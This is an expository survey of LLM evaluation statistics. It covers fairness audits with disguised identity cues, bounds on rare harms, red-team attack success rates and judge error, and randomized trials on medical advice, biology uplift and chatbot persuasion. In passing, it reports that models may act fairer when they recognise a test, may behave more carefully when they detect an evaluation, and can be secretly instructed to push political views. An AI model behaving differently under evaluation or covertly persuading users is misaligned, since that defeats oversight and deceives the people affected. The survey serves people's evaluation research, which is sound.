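In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) replaced explicit labels with a logic puzzle that the model had to solve to learn who was who. Across 13 models and 100 everyday dilemmas, decisions that harmed the person described rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that models behave fairly partly because they can recognise a fairness test from the labels. The rise persisted when models solved the puzzle correctly, so mistaken identity doesn't explain it. But harmful decisions rose for every group, including men and white people, so solving a puzzle before making a moral decision may simply change how models decide. A puzzle about the people's hobbies would have separated these explanations.

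### Why the audits disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when the results are expressed in the same form. High flip rates are compatible with small average gaps because unstable answers produce many flips that cancel out. The pain study's opioid results also don't contradict *EQUITRIAGE*, because a gap like DeepSeek's 4.4 points would fit easily within a 10-point equivalence margin, and with only 50 cases the study might well have missed it. *EQUITRIAGE* had 9,346 pairs and could detect much smaller differences.

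The attribute being tested and the cue that signals it probably explain more of the variation in results. The clearest null results come from labels and names that signal race, while many of the larger effects come from housing, psychiatric history, dialect and caste. Developers may have trained their models to be careful with obvious mentions of race, as Young and Matthews suggest, but none of these studies tested this by comparing a model before and after such training. The less obvious cues also tend to carry more information. Homelessness can affect a patient's health and safety in ways that a first name can't, so evaluators have to decide whether a model should respond to it before they call the response bias.

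Young and Matthews found a disadvantage for women in triage with DeepSeek-V3.1, but no consistent disadvantage in pain ratings with the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The newer model may be fairer, or pain ratings may leave less room for bias than triage does. In the first part of the pain study, the medical facts explained at least 86% of the variation in ratings. The published results can't separate these two explanations because both the model and the task changed.

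Some evidence suggests that models do not simply hide a racial preference whenever they notice a test. If they did, the preference should have appeared in Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, which the models rarely described as tests of bias. It did not appear in hiring, where those rankings were precise enough to be informative. This evidence covers only names and 12 invented applications. An evaluator could learn more by running the same cases on the same model with several kinds of cue, some disguised, and with an irrelevant phrase of similar length as a control.

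## Deciding how many tests a rare harm requires

With too few cases, an audit can miss unequal treatment and a safety test can miss a harm. If an evaluator runs 500 prompts and finds no dangerous answers, the system may be safe, or it may give dangerous answers too rarely for one to appear in 500 tries. Medicine has a simple rule for calculating how common a harm could still be when a test finds none.

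### The rule of three

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. It concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An older agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. This is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old one would cause no reactions in 78% of groups of that size.

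Let p be the probability of harm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For the new contrast agent, the bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

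To exclude a harm rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer. If the rate were exactly 1%, 299 prompts would produce no harmful answers 4.95% of the time, and 298 would do so slightly more than 5% of the time. To exclude a rate above one in a million, the evaluator needs about 3 million prompts. Even a harm that rare matters, because a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would cause it about 1,000 times a day.

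Drug regulators accept much looser bounds before approval. For long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people, enough to exclude a harm more common than 1 in 500. The agency expects some risks to appear only after approval, when incident reports come in from a much larger population.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the 299 prompts are in Spanish, the bound for Spanish speakers is about 10%.

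*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. If a scoring method catches only a share s of the harmful answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used classifier that missed 21 of the 48 answers a human annotator had marked as harmful. At that miss rate, 299 prompts with no detected harm give a bound of 1.8% instead of 1%.

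The bound is a worst case, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback object that it ignores what people already know. A doctor who expects the new contrast agent to resemble the old one might start out 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor would lower their estimate of the risk to about 0.02% and be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. An evaluator with good records on a similar chatbot could reason the same way, but a colleague who doubted the similarity would have no reason to accept the answer.

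### How far a clean result should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) separates the strength of a test result from what people believed beforehand. The calculation starts with two hypotheses about the harm rate. Under the first, the rate is too high, say p₁ = 0.1%. Under the second, it is an acceptable fraction r of p₁, say half, so p₀ = 0.05%.

The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

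Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. All 520 would produce no harm 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

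The next step is to choose how small the ratio has to be. Kaur derives this threshold, τ, from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

τ = 1/(L × O)

L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the prior odds that the system is unsafe. With even odds and a release mistake 100 times as costly, τ is 0.01. Solving for n then gives the number of prompts:

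n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / [p₁ × (1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the higher one. Its first row is the exact version of the rule of three.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1% harm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude this rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
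| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The formula gives the rule of three if the alternative is a system that never causes the harm (r = 0) and τ is 0.05. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate takes about twice as many prompts, because a system with the lower rate would also cause the harm sometimes.

If a developer can afford at most N prompts, turning the formula around gives the lowest harm rate that a clean result can address:

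p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 prompts, the limit is about 1 in 72,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1 in 11,000 at the stricter threshold of 0.01. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. Averaging or reformatting the same results can't raise this ceiling. For harms rarer than the limit, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

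The limit depends on the budget, and 100,000 is only an assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) generated about 3 million answers from each of several small models, but used only 313 different requests.

One harmful answer can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, depending on the rates being compared. At the 0.1% rate, one harmful answer in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate, which is stronger evidence than a clean result, with its ratio of 0.77. At a 1% rate, a clean result is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.07. Even one harmful answer then favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five.

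Comparing two systems takes more prompts than setting a bound on the harm rate of one. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

### Related prompts

The first objection to these formulas is that test prompts are rarely independent. Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and fill in different details, so the answers need the same correction as NOHARM's eleven versions of each case. The *effective sample size* is the number of prompts divided by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template.

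Suppose an evaluator has 500 prompts, made from 50 templates with 10 versions each, and the correlation between answers within a template is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 135. If every answer is safe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the rate of harm, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent prompts.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough method. A *beta-binomial* model, which lets the harm rate vary from template to template, is more principled. With the same numbers, it gives a bound of about 1.4%. The two methods correct the 0.6% by different amounts, but both bounds are more than twice as high.

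An evaluator can't estimate the correlation ρ from a run that found no harm, because every result is the same. They have to take ρ from an earlier test that found some harm, or choose a cautious value. In the worst case, all ten versions of a template always get the same result, so the 500 prompts count as 50 and the upper bound on the harm rate is about 6%.

Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found problems in 4 of the prompts. The 95% interval for the share of problem prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the report didn't count how many of those were harmful, so nobody can calculate the share of harmful answers.

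### Measuring rarer harms with fewer tests

Sampling more answers to each prompt uncovers harms that a single answer misses. When Angell and colleagues took one answer to each of their 313 harmful requests, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Some of this increase could come from errors by the model that scored the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if all 10,000 answers to each were safe.

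To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the unsafe version

The average of these weights, with safe answers counting as zero, estimates the real harm rate. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

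The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, which a simple count could not do. But the researchers checked it against runs of 10,000 answers, where a harm that rare should appear only about once, so the check gives little evidence about much rarer harms. Evaluators also need access to the model's weights, which companies seldom give outsiders.

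Another approach is to prove that the system cannot fail on some inputs, which reduces the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, but that if all but a share w of the inputs are proven safe, it takes only w times that number. Nobody can currently prove this kind of claim about a large language model's answers in general, but a fixed rule in the surrounding software can sometimes serve the same purpose. If the software blocks a dangerous action for 99% of requests, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 30,000 tests drawn from the remaining 1%, instead of 3 million drawn from all requests.

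### Comparing red teams

Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attempts that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

Red teams often count attempts differently. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with 392 tries at each and a second model choosing the best result, while an older attack succeeded on 31% with a single try at each. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to judging one treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. When they repeated ordinary harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an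 old open model, they succeeded on 83% of them, close to the 88% another study had reported for its best attack.

The number of tries can also change which system looks safer. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of requests when they gave one answer per request. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had complied with 74% and Qwen with 64%.

Red teams may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one study and found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They then scored the same 1,040 answers from two models with eight automated methods, and the attack success rate for Llama-3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending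 on the method. Under one method, Llama-2 was more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Under another, Llama-3 was more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), partly because the method flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human annotator found little difference between the models.

Using the same judge for every system doesn't fully solve the problem. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

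measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On system A, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so A's measured rate is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so B's measured rate is 60%. The systems are equally safe, but B looks worse. As with benchmark judges, comparing the judge with human labels separately for each system can reveal these different error rates.

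### Distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones

A red team's failure to break a system is evidence of safety only if the team would have been more likely to break an unsafe one. A high success rate alone does not show that it would, just as a medical test that comes back positive for nearly everyone can't identify who is ill.

In Kaur's illustration, one red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. A second team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. One failure by this team gives a ratio of 0.67, and even five independent failures lower it only to 0.13.

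Evaluators can measure the first rate by trying the procedure on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the results. The second rate is harder to measure because someone must first establish by other means that a system is acceptable. Both rates may also be misleading if the system under test detects the evaluation and behaves more carefully than the reference model did.

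Because skilled testers adapt, their messages can't be counted as separate trials. A tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the last reply, has run one trial. Ten such campaigns without a success are therefore ten trials, and up to 26% of similar campaigns could still succeed. Counting them as 1,000 trials would wrongly lower that bound to 0.3%. The campaigns also have to be independent, with different testers who don't share notes. Even so, a few campaigns by skilled teams may provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts.

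For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the bound also depends on what happens after a failure. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, each of which an agent has failed in all ten tests. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim that the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the agent never being more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

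### Test prompts and real use

The bound from the rule of three, like a benchmark score, applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Suppose 500 independent prompts produce no harmful answers but represent only 90% of a chatbot's real use. The bound for that 90% is 0.6%. In the worst case, every answer in the other 10% is harmful, so the bound for all real use is 0.9 × 0.6% + 10%, or about 10.5%. Testing a million more prompts of the same kind would not bring it below 10%.

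Kaur compared AdvBench and another red-teaming benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Finding no harm on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe for ordinary users. The difference isn't necessarily a flaw in a test meant to represent attackers, and Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

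Small changes in wording can also matter. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Forecasting methods can partly compensate for this by using the spread of harm rates across many prompts to predict the highest rates that will appear later. Angell and colleagues estimated the rates for 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst-case risk in the remaining 70% fairly well. But both parts came from the same collection, which made the task easier than predicting what the public will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) relies on a similar assumption, that past requests resemble future ones, and suggests drawing test prompts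 from earlier use or a small beta test.

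## Running controlled experiments with people

People who use an LLM have to decide what to tell it, interpret its reply and act on it. Doctors guide much of what patients tell them by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on a referral letter and a conversation, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Benchmarks of written cases leave out the step of gathering information, because someone has already selected the relevant symptoms. Researchers can include this step by running a randomized trial in which one group uses the LLM and another does not.

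### Designing the experiment

Participants should resemble the people the finding is about. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched each group to the national population. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether LLMs help untrained people do potentially dangerous laboratory work, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

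The choice of comparison group determines what the result means. Bean and colleagues let theirs use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Their experiment therefore measures what a chatbot adds to the resources people already have. Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet but blocked the AI summaries in search results, which would have given that group some of the treatment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two chatbots designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. This can show which chatbot is better, but not whether any of them is better than a handwritten list of questions.

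The outcome in that study was partly how prepared participants said they felt straight after the conversation. This is a *surrogate outcome*, an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters, here a more useful appointment. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such ratings, because people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the comparison group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, although they had made no better decisions.

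Researchers *preregister* an experiment by publishing the main outcome, the sample size and the planned analysis before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several analyses and report the most impressive. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with LLMs did better at growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A researcher who had not preregistered could have presented the 0.025 result as the main finding. Hong and colleagues had named a different main outcome in advance, and they reported both p-values.

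Researchers can change a preregistered plan as long as they disclose the change. In Bean and colleagues' study, a technical fault left some participants without replies from the chatbot. The researchers replaced 98 people and switched from a fixed number of participants per group to a fixed number of answers. Hong and colleagues lowered the passing mark for one task after the trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group.

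Training also affects the result. Participants who have never used an LLM may get less from it than practised users would, while heavily coached participants no longer resemble the public. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on using LLMs before assigning the groups, so the course could not cause differences between the groups.

Blinding is the hardest part of a drug trial to copy. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and there is no placebo for an LLM, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. People who expect the chatbot to help may try harder, and people who feel they were assigned to the worse group may give up sooner. Researchers can at least blind the people who judge the results. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed those from both groups,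 so the staff who tested them couldn't tell whose they were.

### Medical advice for the public

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for Bean and colleagues, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on which response was best on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

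The 1,298 participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned 997 participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and 301 to the comparison group. Each person could answer for two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers for each model and 600 for the comparison group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group as among people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the comparison group named one in somewhat under half of cases.

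The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The groups of participants did not differ significantly on this measure. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and their mistakes tended to be underestimates of the urgency, which are dangerous. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on each comparison is about 6 percentage points, so the chatbots may have slightly helped or hurt these decisions.

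The calculations also treat the answers as independent, although many participants gave two and all the answers concern the same ten scenarios. The gap in identifying medical conditions is too large for this to explain, but a study of ten common complaints can't show how people would do with rarer ones.

### Where the information was lost

In the transcripts of conversations with participants, the models named a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model. This was about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the scenario directly. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. Users began 16 of them with incomplete information and added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

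At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The scoring rule explains some of this second loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. If each condition had an independent 34% chance of being relevant, shortening the list from 2.21 conditions to 1.33 would lower the success rate from about 60% to 42%, even if participants chose no worse than at random. The study asked participants to name every relevant condition, but they earned only £2.25 and may not have bothered to list them all.

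The models also made mistakes. One suggested calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Bean and colleagues also describe two people who sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the severe headache, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

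### Exam questions and simulated users

The models' scores on medical exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. For all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of people who named a relevant condition with its help. Some models scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded.

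The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied far less than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

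Simulated users could still be useful if they found the same scenarios hard as people did. For the level of care, the match was weak. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and even this estimate is uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated patients' scores and people's scores.

Studies outside medicine have found similar problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that deal with users. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants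 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so an evaluator who relied on them could miss the failures that matter most for fairness.

### Whether newer models would do better

All three models in the medical experiment date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. This is a bigger concern for choosing the level of care, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, than for naming conditions. There, the models alone already succeeded in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could have added at most about 5 points. Newer models may also be better at asking questions and explaining their answers. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit.

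Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The nearest newer study is *SymptomAI* (2026), by Breda, Yousif and colleagues, which ran from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation. The other four were designed to draw out more information and were about 28% more accurate on average. Doctors who read the same transcripts were less accurate than the chatbot, so the chatbot's use of the information was not the weak point.

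These results suggest that better questioning can reduce the first of the two losses. They don't show whether it reduces the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses and not what users concluded or did. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them, and people who already knew their diagnosis may have described their symptoms differently.

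### Novices and dangerous biology

Two experiments from February 2026 tested whether newer LLMs help people without training do biology work that someone could misuse to cause an epidemic. Their main results appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave participants questions and tasks to complete on a computer. Hong and colleagues had participants attempt, in a real laboratory, five tasks that together model making a virus.

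| | Computer-based tasks | Physical laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Assignment | 10 people alternated between having LLMs and not; 47 had one or the other throughout | Random assignment to one group |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without LLMs | Internet without LLMs |
| Main outcome | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks | Completing all three core tasks |
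| Result without LLMs | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Result with LLMs | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

In one experiment, LLMs raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, where the experts had no LLMs and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because ten people produced all the results on the short-answer benchmarks.

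The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. These participants had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4, all newer than the models in the medical experiment. The gap between how well models did alone and how well people did with them therefore remained with these newer models.

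The laboratory result is weaker evidence than "no significant difference" may suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected. A common formula for the number needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

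n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If LLMs doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 317 people per group, four times as many as it had. Its interval is compatible with LLMs cutting success to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

Other results from the laboratory suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This effect is smaller than the one on the computer-based tasks.

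The gap probably comes from the kind of work. It can't come from the age of the models, because both teams used models from the same period and compared them with the internet. Laboratory work requires manual skill and practice at observing, as well as the right answer that a novice needs at a computer. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM.

Zhang and colleagues found an exception in a virology design task, where participants without LLMs scored slightly higher than those with them (58% against 53%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, so much of the LLMs' contribution to other tasks may have been finding information. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

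Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs widen access to expert knowledge, which is compatible with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase how often people completed complex laboratory work. A government worried about biological weapons should not treat the second finding as reassurance about current systems. The models tested are more than a year old, the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and people may have become better at using LLMs since then.

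### Persuasion in surveys and in daily use

Political scientists have tested whether chatbots can change people's minds, and the results depend heavily on how the chatbot reaches people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of having any conversation.

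The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so this is one of the few LLM experiments with some blinding of participants. The blinding may not have worked fully, because the AI sent 294 words at a time within a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching (difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, and may not carry over to doorstep conversations.

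People can state an opinion without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers by this measure, but a little under twice as effective by stated opinion. The donation and opinion experiments used different instructions and partly different models, so the choice of outcome may not explain the whole difference.

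The timing of the measurement mattered even more. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on giving.

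Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied the effect of slipping arguments into a chatbot that people use for other things. They built their own chatbot and let 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

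Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect of hidden persuasion on the full opinion scale was statistically significant only in a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction.

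One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had an opening. It raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every group's home page to create more openings. Velez and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the effect on people the arguments did reach:

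effect on those reached = average effect on the whole group / share reached because of the assignment

The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This method assumes the instruction affected opinions only through those arguments.

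Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants answered questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas many had last seen a hidden argument days or weeks before. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much persuasion can fade. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, but they warn against reading this as causal because these people selected themselves by what they chose to discuss.

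The open conversations are better evidence about how a campaign could use an AI that people agree to talk to, while the eight-week experiment is better evidence about a company that secretly biases a general-purpose chatbot. The experiment does not settle how much influence such a company could have, because the instruction was deliberately mild and covered only one issue. A more forceful instruction would probably persuade more people, but more people would probably notice it. Even with the mild one, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

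### Stakes, time and harms that researchers can't induce

None of the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment was ill. A frightened patient might question the chatbot more carefully than a participant paid £2.25, or might panic and accept the first answer. The donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' study gave away money they had just received from the researchers, and might have been less generous with their own. Low stakes affect both groups in an experiment, so they need not distort the comparison, but these data cannot show whether the difference between groups would grow or shrink if the stakes were higher.

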